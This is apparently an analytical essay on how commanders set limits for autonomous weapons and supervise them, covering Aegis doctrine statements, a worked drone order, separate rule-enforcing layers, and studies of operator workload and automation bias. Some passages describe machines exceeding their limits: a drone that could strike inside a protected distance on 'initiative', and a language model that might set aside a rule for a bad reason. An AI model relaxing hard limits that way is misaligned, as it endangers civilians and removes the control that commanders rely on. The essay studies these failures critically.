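In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

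Other Americans were on the ridge, which made a permissive order risky, even though Ramos mentions no civilians there and a planner might have considered it a good place for one. The radio messages probably also made the movement look more like the enemy's, since men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see enemies. Three sources agreed, so Ramos had good reason to put p close to 1. But if the first report had influenced the other two, their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

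Ramos concludes that a human should keep the decision to kill, although he thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped him that day. His story supports using such software better than it supports human control. An experienced officer with good optics, radios and air support made this mistake, and a machine with the same information might have made it too.

### Deveraux's three missions

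Deveraux describes three kinds of mission for autonomous weapons: hunting critical targets, protecting a force and denying terrain to the enemy. His future scenarios assume better technology than armies have now, and he expects the first such weapons to operate far from civilians and friendly troops.

A headquarters would send drones deep into enemy territory to hunt critical targets such as air-defence radars, command posts and long-range rocket launchers. It could limit them to suspected enemy areas and to the hours when its own aircraft are most vulnerable. If they found nothing, they would return or destroy themselves. M is high, because a surviving radar can help to shoot down aircraft, and a military radar's signal is distinctive.

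Command posts are a harder case. Deveraux suggests that drones could look for tents with heavy radio emissions, but a field hospital or a relief agency's camp might also match. For tents, p is lower and W much higher, so the same mission may need two permissions, one that lets the drones attack radars on their own and another that requires them to get approval before attacking tents. Deveraux also expects many of these strikes to go unobserved, so the headquarters might never learn that its target profile was wrong.

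To protect a unit, a swarm of small drones would surround it and ram enemy drones. The swarm would have one zone for flying and another for scanning and attacking, and an operator would supervise it on a tablet. W is low when the target has no crew, which makes a permissive order easier to defend. Deveraux would let the commander release the operator from supervising the swarm if the unit came under attack or risked losing its position.

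That partly fits the model. An attack on the unit raises M, and an operator who is busy fighting will answer too late. But W may also rise, for example if a friendly helicopter arrives to collect the wounded. Deveraux recognises that the drones may have difficulty telling friend from foe, especially if the enemy uses electronic countermeasures. A commander could deal with this by permitting attacks only on objects too small to carry a person.

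Loitering munitions would deny terrain by forming a minefield in the air. In one version, they attack only armoured or tracked vehicles inside a boundary, and the commander can switch them off to let neutral traffic through. In another, they watch a supply road and attack any group of three or more vehicles, or a bulk fuel carrier. The first version excludes nearly all civilian traffic, but the second could include an aid convoy or a tanker taking fuel to a town. The second would therefore be acceptable only on a road the commander knows civilians have stopped using. Deveraux would let the munitions continue unsupervised if communications were poor, so a supply road could stay under attack for days, and the commander's knowledge of who uses it would soon be out of date.

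### The seven CNAS principles

Work's CNAS paper offers a more general guide to such decisions. It proposes seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions, which in summary are:

1. A responsible human chain of command oversees every use and sets its objectives, rules and limits.
2. Only humans may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, including activating an autonomous weapon.
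3. Humans cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must know enough about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.
5. Once a human has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within authorised limits.
6. An attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgment if it is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervision during the attack is optional.
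7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and must investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

The fourth principle is the most useful for choosing a permission, because it requires the information a commander needs to estimate p and W. The commander cannot satisfy it if nobody has tested the software in similar surroundings.

The fifth and sixth make asking a human optional. Work defends this with the example of the CBU-105 bomb, whose 40 small warheads attack within seconds of their release. Having a person approve each one would take 40 operators. He also warns that a general requirement for supervision could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might kill more civilians. His argument is good for warheads released over a group of tanks that somebody has already chosen, but weaker for drones that search for hours, because there is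 time to ask and more can change.

None of the seven principles specifies the level of confidence required before a weapon attacks. A threshold of 0.17 for the ship and one of 0.95 for the street could both comply with all of them. The principles make a commander answerable for the choice of permission, but leave that choice to rules of engagement and the commander's judgment.

### Who may set, loosen or change a permission

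According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's text, the secretary of defense (now called the secretary of war) approves the American standing rules of engagement, and commanders at every level set their own mission rules within them.

Commanders can tighten these rules more easily than they can loosen them. The *Operational Law Handbook* states that generally only the president, the secretary or a combatant commander (the head of a regional or functional command) can permit a weapon or tactic that the rules restrict. Lower commanders are delegated only restrictive measures. A commander who further restricts rules that the secretary has approved must still notify the secretary through the chain of command. But where no restriction applies, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic without asking first. Superiors who want their subordinates to use autonomous weapons sparingly therefore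 have to put that in the rules.

One of the largest changes is to declare an enemy force hostile, which only certain authorities may do. Before the declaration, troops generally have to observe a hostile act or hostile intent before they can attack. Afterwards, they can attack members of that force on sight, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. A machine would then need a different target profile, because it would have to recognise who belongs to the force instead of who is attacking.

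Superiors can also delegate the decision to someone closer to the fighting. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, air defence authority, including the authority to identify and engage aircraft, should be held at the lowest practical level. *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that during the campaign against Islamic State, the American-led coalition let the commander of its task force or his deputy approve certain strikes that risked civilian casualties. A Pentagon spokesman said that this made the force faster and left its standards unchanged. In the terms of the model, the coalition had reduced the delay in asking for permission without changing the threshold. The threshold could still shift, since commanders closer to the fighting may give more weight to the threat in front of them.

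Expanding the area a permission covers can also loosen it. The Department of War's *Fact Sheet C UAS Policy in the US Homeland* describes new authority for base commanders to act against drones beyond an installation's fence line. A drone outside the fence is more likely to belong to a hobbyist or a business than one over the base, so the same evidence should count for less there.

During an operation, commanders change the rules through formal messages. The handbook by Cole and colleagues provides formats for requesting, authorising and implementing a change. The rules can change often in the first few days, and the American handbook advises military lawyers to make sure they see every new message at once.

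Human units can read such a message and adjust, but somebody has to translate it into settings for a machine. A machine that is out of contact may pass up some targets if it misses an order loosening its permission, but if it misses an order tightening the permission, it may attack people or vehicles the commander has just put off limits. An expiry time therefore matters most for a permission a commander has loosened in an emergency.

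## Turning an order into limits a machine obeys

A commander can tell a lieutenant to keep enemy armour away from a bridge and expect him to work out the rest, but an order to a machine must be stated in terms of things it can measure or look up, such as a speed, a distance or an hour of the day. Somebody has to convert the order before the fight, and the US Navy has done this on its ships since the 1980s.

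### What crews load into Aegis

Aegis is the system that connects radar to weapons on more than 80 American warships. Its central computer follows rules that the crew loads in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, explains that each is an if-then rule about a track, meaning an object that the radar is following. The "if" part can test:

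- where the track is (range, bearing and altitude)
- how it is moving (course, speed, whether it is approaching and how close it will pass)
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater
- how it answers an electronic query about which side it is on
- what identity it already has in the system

In simplified form, a statement might cover any airborne track that is close, low, fast and approaching, and has not identified itself as friendly. The statement doesn't need the word "hostile" because the crew has replaced it with measurements that few things other than an attacking missile would produce over open water.

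The "then" part sets how much the system may do by itself. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Directs the whole engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Part of the calculation for the shot | Decides and fires |
| Auto SM | More of the calculation | Must still act before the missile leaves |
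| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the statement | Can step in to stop it |

Captains can mix these settings. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning.

Scharre watched a crew run all four modes in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto cut that by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told him that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But a watch of ten or twelve people can miss something when missiles arrive from several directions while the ship is also fighting small boats and directing aircraft.

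Months before a deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts statements to suit the threats in the region, and the captain approves them. The crew groups the statements into packages so that one button can activate a whole set in seconds. When the ship arrives, the crew turns the statements on with the weapons disabled, to see whether any local traffic would trigger them. A key called the Fire Inhibit Switch cuts the power needed to launch, so a mistake in the statements cannot fire a missile during the test. Only the captain, or an officer to whom the captain has delegated the authority in writing, may activate a statement. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with none active, provided they were tested and ready.

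The people who command the ship therefore write its permissions. Scharre contrasts this with the Army's Patriot missile batteries in 2003. Their crews could choose among a handful of modes, but designers had written the rules for those modes years earlier, and the crews did not always understand what the designers had intended.

Aegis operators whom Montgomery interviewed did not fully trust the automatic modes, partly because they did not understand how the statements interact. The number of pairs that might overlap grows quickly, reaching 190 with 20 active statements. Galluch's crews test for overlaps, but Scharre points out that a test before a war shows only how the statements respond to peacetime traffic. Montgomery nonetheless thinks the Navy relies too much on having a person approve each shot. As anti-ship missiles get faster, approval takes up a larger share of the time available.

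### Petraeus and Flanagan: command as setting limits

Aegis protects one ship, with its crew on board. In *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan argue that commanders will have to do something similar for whole formations of drones and ground vehicles, most of them far away.

Petraeus and Flanagan begin their argument with jamming in Ukraine. Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes, so success depends on how well they have programmed the software that takes over. Petraeus and Flanagan expect a further step, "autonomy from launch", in which machines coordinate with each other and choose among authorised actions from the start of a mission. People would watch and could redirect or abort the mission while communications lasted. Such a force would save the time it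 takes staffs to prepare options, commanders to decide, and orders to reach pilots. They conclude that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

If that is right, commanders can no longer direct machines during the fight and must specify beforehand what the machines may do, what they may not do and how they should respond to conditions the commanders did not anticipate. In the essay's example, a commander authorises attacks on enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor but requires human confirmation before an attack on any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The commander also sets geographic boundaries, time limits and criteria for aborting, and plans for lost communications.

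Petraeus and Flanagan compare this to delegating to a trusted subordinate, but say it needs far more rigorous planning because the subordinate is software. They want people to keep making some judgments in every kind of conflict, including when to escalate and whether a strike serves its political purpose. They also want armed forces to train commanders who can program these machines or direct programmers, and to treat software engineers as essential staff. The United States has no joint doctrine for autonomous formations. Revising core doctrine there normally takes at least 15 months, while Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks.

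There is a strong case for preparing limits in advance wherever jamming is likely, but less support for the claim that whoever waits for approval will lose. The essay's main battlefield example is a Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 that used only unmanned systems, and people piloted those systems throughout. The attackers lost none of them to jamming, which the essay credits to careful planning and disciplined communications. According to the essay, autonomy from launch is still at an early stage, with thousands of drones that can find and strike targets by themselves among millions that cannot.

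### The parts of an order

Some of these limits existed in older weapons such as LOCAAS, which had a target library and a bounded search area. Robert Work notes in a paper for CNAS that the Pentagon's 2012 directive also required a weapon to stop, or to ask a person before continuing, if it could not finish an engagement in the time its commander intended.

A fuller order, built around the corridor example, might read like this:

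> Between 04:00 and 06:00 today, the six drones of this flight may attack armoured vehicles moving inside the marked corridor. They may make up to four attacks in total. They must have the duty officer's confirmation before attacking within 500 metres of the marked hospital or school, or if they detect anyone on foot within 50 metres of the vehicle. They may not attack a vehicle that shows a medical emblem or a white flag. Each drone stops attacking and returns at 06:00, after the flight's fourth attack, on recall, or if it can no longer fix its own position. If any check fails or gives no clear result, the drone may not attack.

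Each part becomes stored data that the drone compares with a reading:

| Part of the order | What the drone stores | What it compares this with | How the comparison can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Features of armoured vehicles and a minimum score | Camera and heat sensor | Something else produces the same features |
| Boundary | Corners of the corridor | Estimated position of the vehicle | The estimate is off |
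| Start and expiry | Two times | Clock | Events overtake the order before 06:00 |
| Maximum number of attacks | Four for the flight | A shared count | Drones out of contact cannot share a count |
| Protected places | Coordinates of the hospital and school | Estimated distance | A clinic that opened yesterday is not on the list |
| Conditions that require a human | The 500-metre and 50-metre limits | Estimated distance and camera | People inside a building do not appear |
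| Conditions that end the mission | Expiry, count, recall, loss of position | Clock, counter, radio and self-tests | A recall may not get through |

The limit of four attacks is hard to enforce across a group. If all six drones lose contact with each other and each still has the whole allowance, they could make 24 attacks. The staff could instead allot one attack each to four of the drones and none to the other two. That caps the total at four even if communications fail, but a drone with no attacks allotted may be the only one to find a target.

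### One vehicle goes through the checks

At 05:20 one of the drones detects a large moving object. Before it may attack, the object has to pass every check in turn:

1. **Is the order in force?** The time is between 04:00 and 06:00, the flight has made one attack, and no recall has arrived. The check passes.
2. **Is the drone working properly?** Its camera passes a self-test, and it can place objects to within 30 metres. The check passes.
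3. **Is the object inside the corridor?** It is about 200 metres inside the nearest edge, far more than the possible error. The check passes.
4. **Does it match the profile?** It scores 0.97 against a minimum of 0.95, and it is moving. The check passes.
5. **Does it show an emblem or a white flag?** The camera finds neither on the side it can see. The check passes.
6. **Is it clear of people on foot and of protected places?** The camera shows nobody nearby. The estimated distance to the school is 520 metres, so the true distance could be anything from 490 to 550. The drone cannot rule out a distance below 500, so it has to ask.

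The drone sends a picture to the duty officer and waits. If no answer comes, it does not attack. Under the order, the drone may attack only if every check passes, and an unclear reading counts as a failure.

Suppose the officer recognises an armoured ambulance with its emblem covered in mud and refuses permission to attack. Two minutes later, the vehicle is 600 metres from the school. The drone runs the checks again, and they all pass without requiring her confirmation. It is now permitted to attack the same vehicle, because the order tied her confirmation to a place rather than a vehicle.

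A soldier would hardly need to be told that the refusal still applied, but the drone needs another clause saying that a refusal covers that vehicle for the rest of the mission. The drone must then recognise the vehicle again after the vehicle passes behind a building, which adds another comparison that can go wrong.

### Directives written in advance

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts from the commander's responsibility instead of the machine's checks. Her *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) examines whether a person can be responsible for an action that happens too fast, too slowly or in too many places at once to follow. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they refuse in case they later become unable to decide.

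A commander would prepare one with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would work through the mission in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow and judge each decision. The commander would then sign the result. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

1. a description of the machine and its weaknesses
2. the conditions in which it can operate, such as terrain and weather
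3. the missions and parameters that the directive authorises
4. the legal and other rules that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk
6. who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer
7. safety procedures
8. what to do with a damaged machine
9. records for review afterwards

Most of this list is for people to read. Only the third item closely resembles the data in the sample order, though parts of the others could become settings. The rest is meant to show that the commander understood what the order would do. Devitt takes this idea from medicine, where a patient's consent carries less weight if the doctor withheld relevant facts. Likewise, a commander who received only part of the information about a machine would not be fully responsible for authorising it.

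Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that medical care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and no conversation covers every combination of disease and treatment. She answers that engineers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for. But relatives and doctors read care directives at the bedside and can see when the patient's situation differs from the one the patient had in mind, an advantage that her directives for machines would lack.

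She holds that if using an autonomous weapon is justified at all, a directive should set out the justification. She does not endorse any particular weapon. Her less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

### Giving a machine the commander's intent

Hepworth and colleagues borrow the phrase for the title of *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) but would give the machine more latitude. Their proposal builds on mission command, the modern form of the Prussian practice of general directives. A commander would state the intent and the limits, and the machine would choose how to act within them.

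They illustrate this with a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded and enemy fire keeps aircraft away, so the commander sends the soldier to a field hospital on an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the middle one, which is partly hidden by trees. The commander also prioritises concealment over speed and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey.

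Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the message arrives.

The chapter presents the detour as disciplined initiative, meaning independent action that serves the commander's purpose. That is reasonable for a rescue, because the soldier might die if the vehicle stopped to wait for an answer. In an attack, the same behaviour would be alarming. A drone that lost its link 480 metres from a school could strike on the same logic, since the commander wanted the tank destroyed and 20 metres made little difference. An order therefore has to separate preferences that a machine may trade against each other, such as the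 5 per cent, from limits that it may never relax, such as the 500 metres.

Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise Robert Bunker's earlier assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines. Bunker answered "yes and no" for commander's intent, orders and initiative. They change all three to yes, with initiative kept within functional bounds. The story is weak evidence for these changes because its authors chose the outcome. They also acknowledge a large gap in the research. Studies of shared understanding between people and robots measure only the people's understanding, and nobody has settled what it would mean for the machine to understand.

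### A separate layer that can refuse

If engineers cannot be sure how a machine will interpret an order, they can put a simpler program between its decisions and its weapons. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a design in which several kinds of software react, plan and replan, while a separate layer checks every action they propose against the rules of engagement, human authorisation and geographic limits. The layer is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. In the company's example, a drone team finds a target, works out how to strike it, then stops because it lacks authority for the next step. BAE Systems sells military equipment, and the article describes a concept and gives no test results.

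The design helps because engineers can inspect and test a short list of fixed rules, even if they cannot predict everything that a large neural network will propose. The key on an Aegis ship is a cruder safeguard of the same kind, since the computer cannot fire a missile while the power is off, whatever it calculates.

*Law at the Speed of AI* would extend the idea to the chain of command. Rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent would run as software clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For some classes of attack, several designated officers would each have a separately administered checking system, and the machine could use force only if all of them returned "allow". A single hacked or faulty component could not authorise an attack on its own. The proposal leaves its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

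It also promises to apply the commander's judgment to each engagement "at the speed of the system". The machine would actually apply a clause the commander approved earlier. If three officers approve the same mistaken clause, all three systems will allow the same mistaken attack.

Even simple rules need a settled order of priority. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses rules with exceptions, which its software reads from top to bottom, with the last one overriding the others. In a military version, the basic rule might be to attack armoured vehicles. One exception requires human approval if the vehicle is near a school, and another permits an immediate attack if the vehicle is firing on friendly troops. When a vehicle is firing from beside a school, the machine attacks immediately if the firing exception comes last, but needs approval if the school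 exception does. Both versions contain the same words, so a commander who doesn't know the priority rule could approve the wrong one.

### Orders in ordinary language

Commanders write orders in ordinary language, and some researchers want machines to work from that wording. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) tries this by rewriting the British Highway Code's rules on junctions in a restricted form of English that both people and computers can use. One rule tells drivers to wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic. Drivers know roughly what that means, but software needs extra rules to define it. Military orders contain many such phrases, and an enemy has reason to exploit how a programmer has defined them.

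A language model can handle a phrase like "safe gap" without an exact definition. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) uses a language model to plan the actions of machines guarding a checkpoint. The system retrieves the relevant rules from a written list, and a component called JudgeLLM checks the resulting plan against them. Ten of the rules are rules of engagement, which forbid lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, require the system to try de-escalation first, and make defensive monitoring the default when intent is ambiguous. An operator's instructions cannot override these ten rules.

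These rules are sensible for a soldier, but a machine that took them literally would sometimes fail to act when it should. One rule limits it to observing and reporting whenever it suspects that noncombatants are present, which is nearly always the case at a checkpoint. It would have to keep observing while a gunman shot at people waiting in the queue. A language model might recognise that the rule was never meant for that case and set it aside. But it could also set aside a rule for a bad reason, so BAE's design puts fixed rules after the planning software.

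An instruction in ordinary language can also take many attempts to get right. Devitt mentions a designer who in 2022 gave an image generator hundreds of phrases before it produced a suitable magazine cover. A commander could experiment like that in simulation, but not with live weapons.

### Where the conversion fails

A machine can follow a rule exactly as written and still accept the wrong vehicles if its software misidentifies them. Suppose ten enemy armoured vehicles and 500 other vehicles pass through the corridor. The software recognises 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of the others for them. It will report about 9.5 correct matches and ten false ones, so just over half of the vehicles that pass the profile check are the wrong kind.

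Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when the object is a cardboard cut-out. Montgomery notes that even over water, weather and a cluttered coastline can make a radar report contacts that do not exist. A system following a doctrine statement will assess such a contact as if it were real.

A separate checking layer helps little if it relies on the same sensor as the system it checks. Two independent checks that each miss one error in 100 will together miss one in 10,000. If both use the same camera image, they may well miss the same errors, and the combined rate would stay close to one in 100. These layers are therefore likely to be much better at enforcing times, boundaries and attack counts than at confirming what an object is.

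Some words in an order correspond to no reliable sensor pattern. "Hostile" describes a person's allegiance or intention. Aegis can use measurements to stand in for that over open water, but an armed man on a street may be a fighter, a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his stock. "Surrendering" can look like raised hands, a white cloth, a dropped rifle or a crew climbing out of a tank, and some of those movements also occur in an attack.

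"Excessive harm" is harder still, because the law weighs expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and that advantage depends on the plan. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal if an enemy brigade will cross it tonight, but very little if the brigade has gone another way. A machine can't determine which is true from camera images of the bridge.

Staffs can write substitutes, such as the rule about people within 50 metres. A substitute will block some attacks that a careful commander would approve and allow others that the commander would reject, such as an attack on a tank beside a house where a family is sheltering in the cellar. Staffs also cannot examine every case in advance, because twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million combinations.

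### The reply that orders to people leave gaps too

Defenders of this approach can answer that no order has ever covered everything. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. People also don't always fill the gaps in an order well. Scharre argues that Aegis, following a well-written statement, would not have fired on the airliner that the crew of the Vincennes shot down, because the plane was on a commercial route and transmitting an identification signal.

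Commanders can also test a machine more thoroughly than they can test a subordinate. An Aegis crew can disable the weapons, watch for days how its statements respond to real traffic, and then correct them. No commander can put a lieutenant through the same ambush a thousand times, or be sure that the next lieutenant will act the same way. And if the machine refuses to fire by default, a gap in the order will often lead to a missed target instead of a wrongful attack.

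This is a good argument for machines with narrow tasks and easily measured targets, but it is weaker as a comparison with mission command. Donald Vandergriff, a military writer whom Simonetti and Tripodi quote, says officers are given latitude in return for professionalism, after strenuous standards have identified the few who are fit for it. Goose Green also counts against detailed orders, the kind machines need most.

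Refusal by default also protects only when a reading is missing or a condition is not met. The muddy ambulance 600 metres from the school meets every condition in the order, so the drone will attack it unless somebody is still watching and can stop the attack.

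## What a supervisor can notice and stop

To save the muddy ambulance, the duty officer has to be looking at the right drone's picture, recognise the vehicle and get an order through before the shot. Experiments give some idea of how well people do this kind of work, and warship and missile battery crews have done it in combat since the 1980s.

### The executive's work after launch

Once the machines are active, the person in charge can do five things:

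| Action | Example with the six drones over the corridor | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Notice that the drones have made three attacks in ten minutes, where the staff expected one | A display of what the drones detect and intend to do |
| Veto | Refuse the attack on the ambulance | Enough time between the proposal and the shot |
| Retask | Send two drones to search the northern end | Knowing which drones are free and how much battery they have |
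| Tighten | Make every drone ask before attacking, because refugees have appeared | The new setting reaching every drone |
| Recall | End the mission early and bring the drones back | A working link, and a weapon that can still turn back |

Tightening the permission can prevent more mistakes than a veto, which stops only one attack, although discussions of human supervision usually concentrate on the veto. If the officer sees refugees on the road and makes all six drones ask before firing, she also prevents attacks she would never have had time to examine one by one. But she has to notice the refugees first, and a drone whose order concerns armoured vehicles may not report them.

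Vetoes and recalls also work only if they arrive in time. If a drone starts its dive 500 metres from the target and flies at 50 metres a second, the officer has ten seconds to see the mistake and stop the strike, and after that she can only prevent further ones.

### How many machines one person can handle

Researchers who study robot operators have a standard estimate of how many machines one person can supervise. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to understand its situation and give it instructions. The number of machines one person can handle, known as the span of control or fan-out, is

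N = (NT + IT)/IT

Suppose each drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. It takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, so one operator can handle 75/15 = 5 drones. If better software lets each drone work alone for 285 seconds, the operator can handle 20. If each drone still works alone for 60 seconds but needs only five seconds of attention, the operator can handle 13, but an operator can also get down to five seconds by looking less carefully.

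*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in an early study by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, though they thought the number would depend heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots supervising inspection drones, used Olsen and Wood's formula to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15. It estimated that each drone would need a pilot about once every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38 seconds, including five to work out what was happening. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. Five seconds may be enough to understand a collision warning, but deciding whether a vehicle is an ambulance could take much longer.

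The formula also uses averages, which hide moments when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that ten laboratory robots would occupy between 8.5 and 31 per cent of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warned that these averages set no upper limit on how many alerts could arrive together or how long they could wait. In the example with five drones, each needs attention a fifth of the time. If the drones need attention independently of one another, then when one does, there is a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one of the other four does too. In a battle the overlap would probably be worse, because a single event, such as the arrival of an enemy column, can trigger alerts from every drone in the area.

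### When proposals outnumber reviews

A drone may waste time or miss a target if it has to wait for the operator. Giving it permission to fire unless somebody vetoes the attack removes that wait.

Suppose a force proposes 12 attacks a minute and a person needs ten seconds to review each one. One reviewer can examine only six of the 12. If the machines need approval to attack, the other six attacks do not happen. If they can attack unless the reviewer vetoes it, those six go ahead unreviewed every minute, or 360 in an hour. If two proposals in 100 are wrong, about seven of those 360 attacks will be wrong, however good the reviewer is.

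The commander could clear the queue by adding a second reviewer, limiting the machines to six proposals a minute, or allowing only five seconds to review each proposal. The last option requires neither more staff nor fewer proposals, and the records would still show that a person had reviewed every attack.

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify 12,000 targets a week. At ten seconds each, checking them all would take 33 hours, less than one analyst's working week. At five minutes each, it would take 1,000 hours, the work of 25 full-time analysts. A government that says people validate its targets should be able to say how long they spend on each one. The Cipher Brief recommends reserving human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and letting machines handle fast, high-volume defence under supervision.

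### OFFSET: one commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested much larger groups in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which held its last field exercise in November 2021. Teams sent small drones and ground robots through mock towns at army training sites to find and secure targets.

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of one team's commanders during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell. A single commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town. The commander gave orders to groups, such as surveying a building, and software could choose the vehicles and plan their routes. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Only 3.2 per cent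 of the 12,181 usable estimates exceeded the threshold for overload, and Adams and her colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

The commander had a harder time on 16 November, when important visitors came to watch and the team tried to keep every vehicle busy. In the first 35 minutes, 74 vehicles went out and 16.2 per cent of the estimates indicated overload. The longest spell of overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came a few minutes after the visitors left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. The day's highest single reading also came while the commander was checking what had happened to the vehicles. Someone supervising armed drones would need to know their status before deciding what to stop.

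The result is encouraging about giving orders to many robots but weak evidence about vetoing attacks. The only two commanders had both worked on the project since 2017, and other team members watched for safety problems and changed batteries. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a model's average values for visual workload, although the job is mostly visual. The "hostiles" were printed tags that the software identified from a list, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a fighter. The study measured the commanders' strain but did not measure how many wrong attacks they would have caught.

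*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that in a separate DARPA contest for robots exploring underground, a lone supervisor noticed robots giving the wrong type or location for objects they had found. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

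### Experiments on attention and AI advice

More recent experiments have tested smaller parts of the job. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. After an increase of eight or twelve, people did worse than viewers who had already been watching a swarm of that size, and after a decrease of eight or twelve they did slightly better.

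A real system could flag a missing drone automatically, so the test measures attention more than a supervisor's usual work. But it suggests that an operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones will notice the least just after the handover.

A supervisor also has to decide when to trust the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 West Point cadets for automation bias and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they were then given advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong.

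In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to the public.

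These results suggest that military training helps, though the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. It is based on nearly as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it.

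The experiment measured only one kind of automation bias, acting on bad advice. It could not measure the failure to act when a machine gives no warning, which is the mistake the duty officer makes if she overlooks the ambulance. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the machine may therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

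More time does not always help either. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team adopted an AI system's plan that ignored resource limits. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that the plan was flawed, yet one still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it comes from officers on a staff course who were not under fire.

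### Swarmer's crew of three

Some Ukrainian crews already supervise small groups of armed drones in combat, using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Defense One (2025) reports that a crew of three, a planner, a navigator and an operator, does work that previously took nine people. They usually fly three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. The Decoder reports that crews typically use three to eight drones and that tests have used up to 25.

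The operator marks the area to search. When the scout finds a target, the operator authorises the attack, and the drones select which of them will strike and when. The operator can also abort the mission. On the eight-step scale of permissions, this is the step where a person confirms each target.

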